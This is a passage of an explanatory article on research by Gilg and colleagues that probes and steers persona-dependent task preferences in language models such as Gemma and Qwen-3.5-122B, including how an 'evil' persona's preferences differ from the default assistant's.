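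In another test, the researchers presented harmful or harmless replies as the model's own and scored them with the probe. The probe scored harmless replies 4.5 points higher with the default assistant, but harmful ones 1.2 points higher with the evil character. A probe trained on a separate program's representation of the same text still scored harmless replies higher, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

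The same internal direction affected choices. When the researchers added it to the model's activity for one task and subtracted it for the other, the chance that the assistant chose the favored task ranged from about 1 percent at one extreme to 99 percent at the other. Averaged over six personas, the range was 5 to 95 percent. The researchers could also make the evil character choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its persona instructions more closely.

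These results fit a shared mechanism that registers what is good from the current persona's point of view, not a preference that stays the same under every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a preference across probes trained on different personas and found no clear evidence of one. Whether the model has one preference or many depends on whether we count the mechanism, which the personas partly share, or their rankings of the tasks, which differ.

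A model's preferences can be stable across ordinary prompts and still change greatly when a prompt describes someone with different tastes. When the researchers added "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt, the new preference scores correlated with the original ones at 0.975. In the earlier report on the same project, prompts that gave the model specific likes and dislikes lowered the correlation to 0.11.

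The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker than the evidence that preferences change. A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6 percent of the variation in the evil character's preferences. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a sadistic character with the same name, so the result may depend on the prompt, the tasks or where in the network the researchers look. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* called the representation "largely shared" in its conference abstract, but the later version says only that some information transfers.

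Results from a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, are less favorable. Probes predicted its default preferences at 0.94, even better than Gemma's, but adding the direction to its activity didn't control its choices in the same way. Probes for the default assistant and for a version trained to be sadistic were each essentially useless for predicting the other's preferences. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to reuse one mechanism for many characters, while a larger one has room for separate mechanisms.
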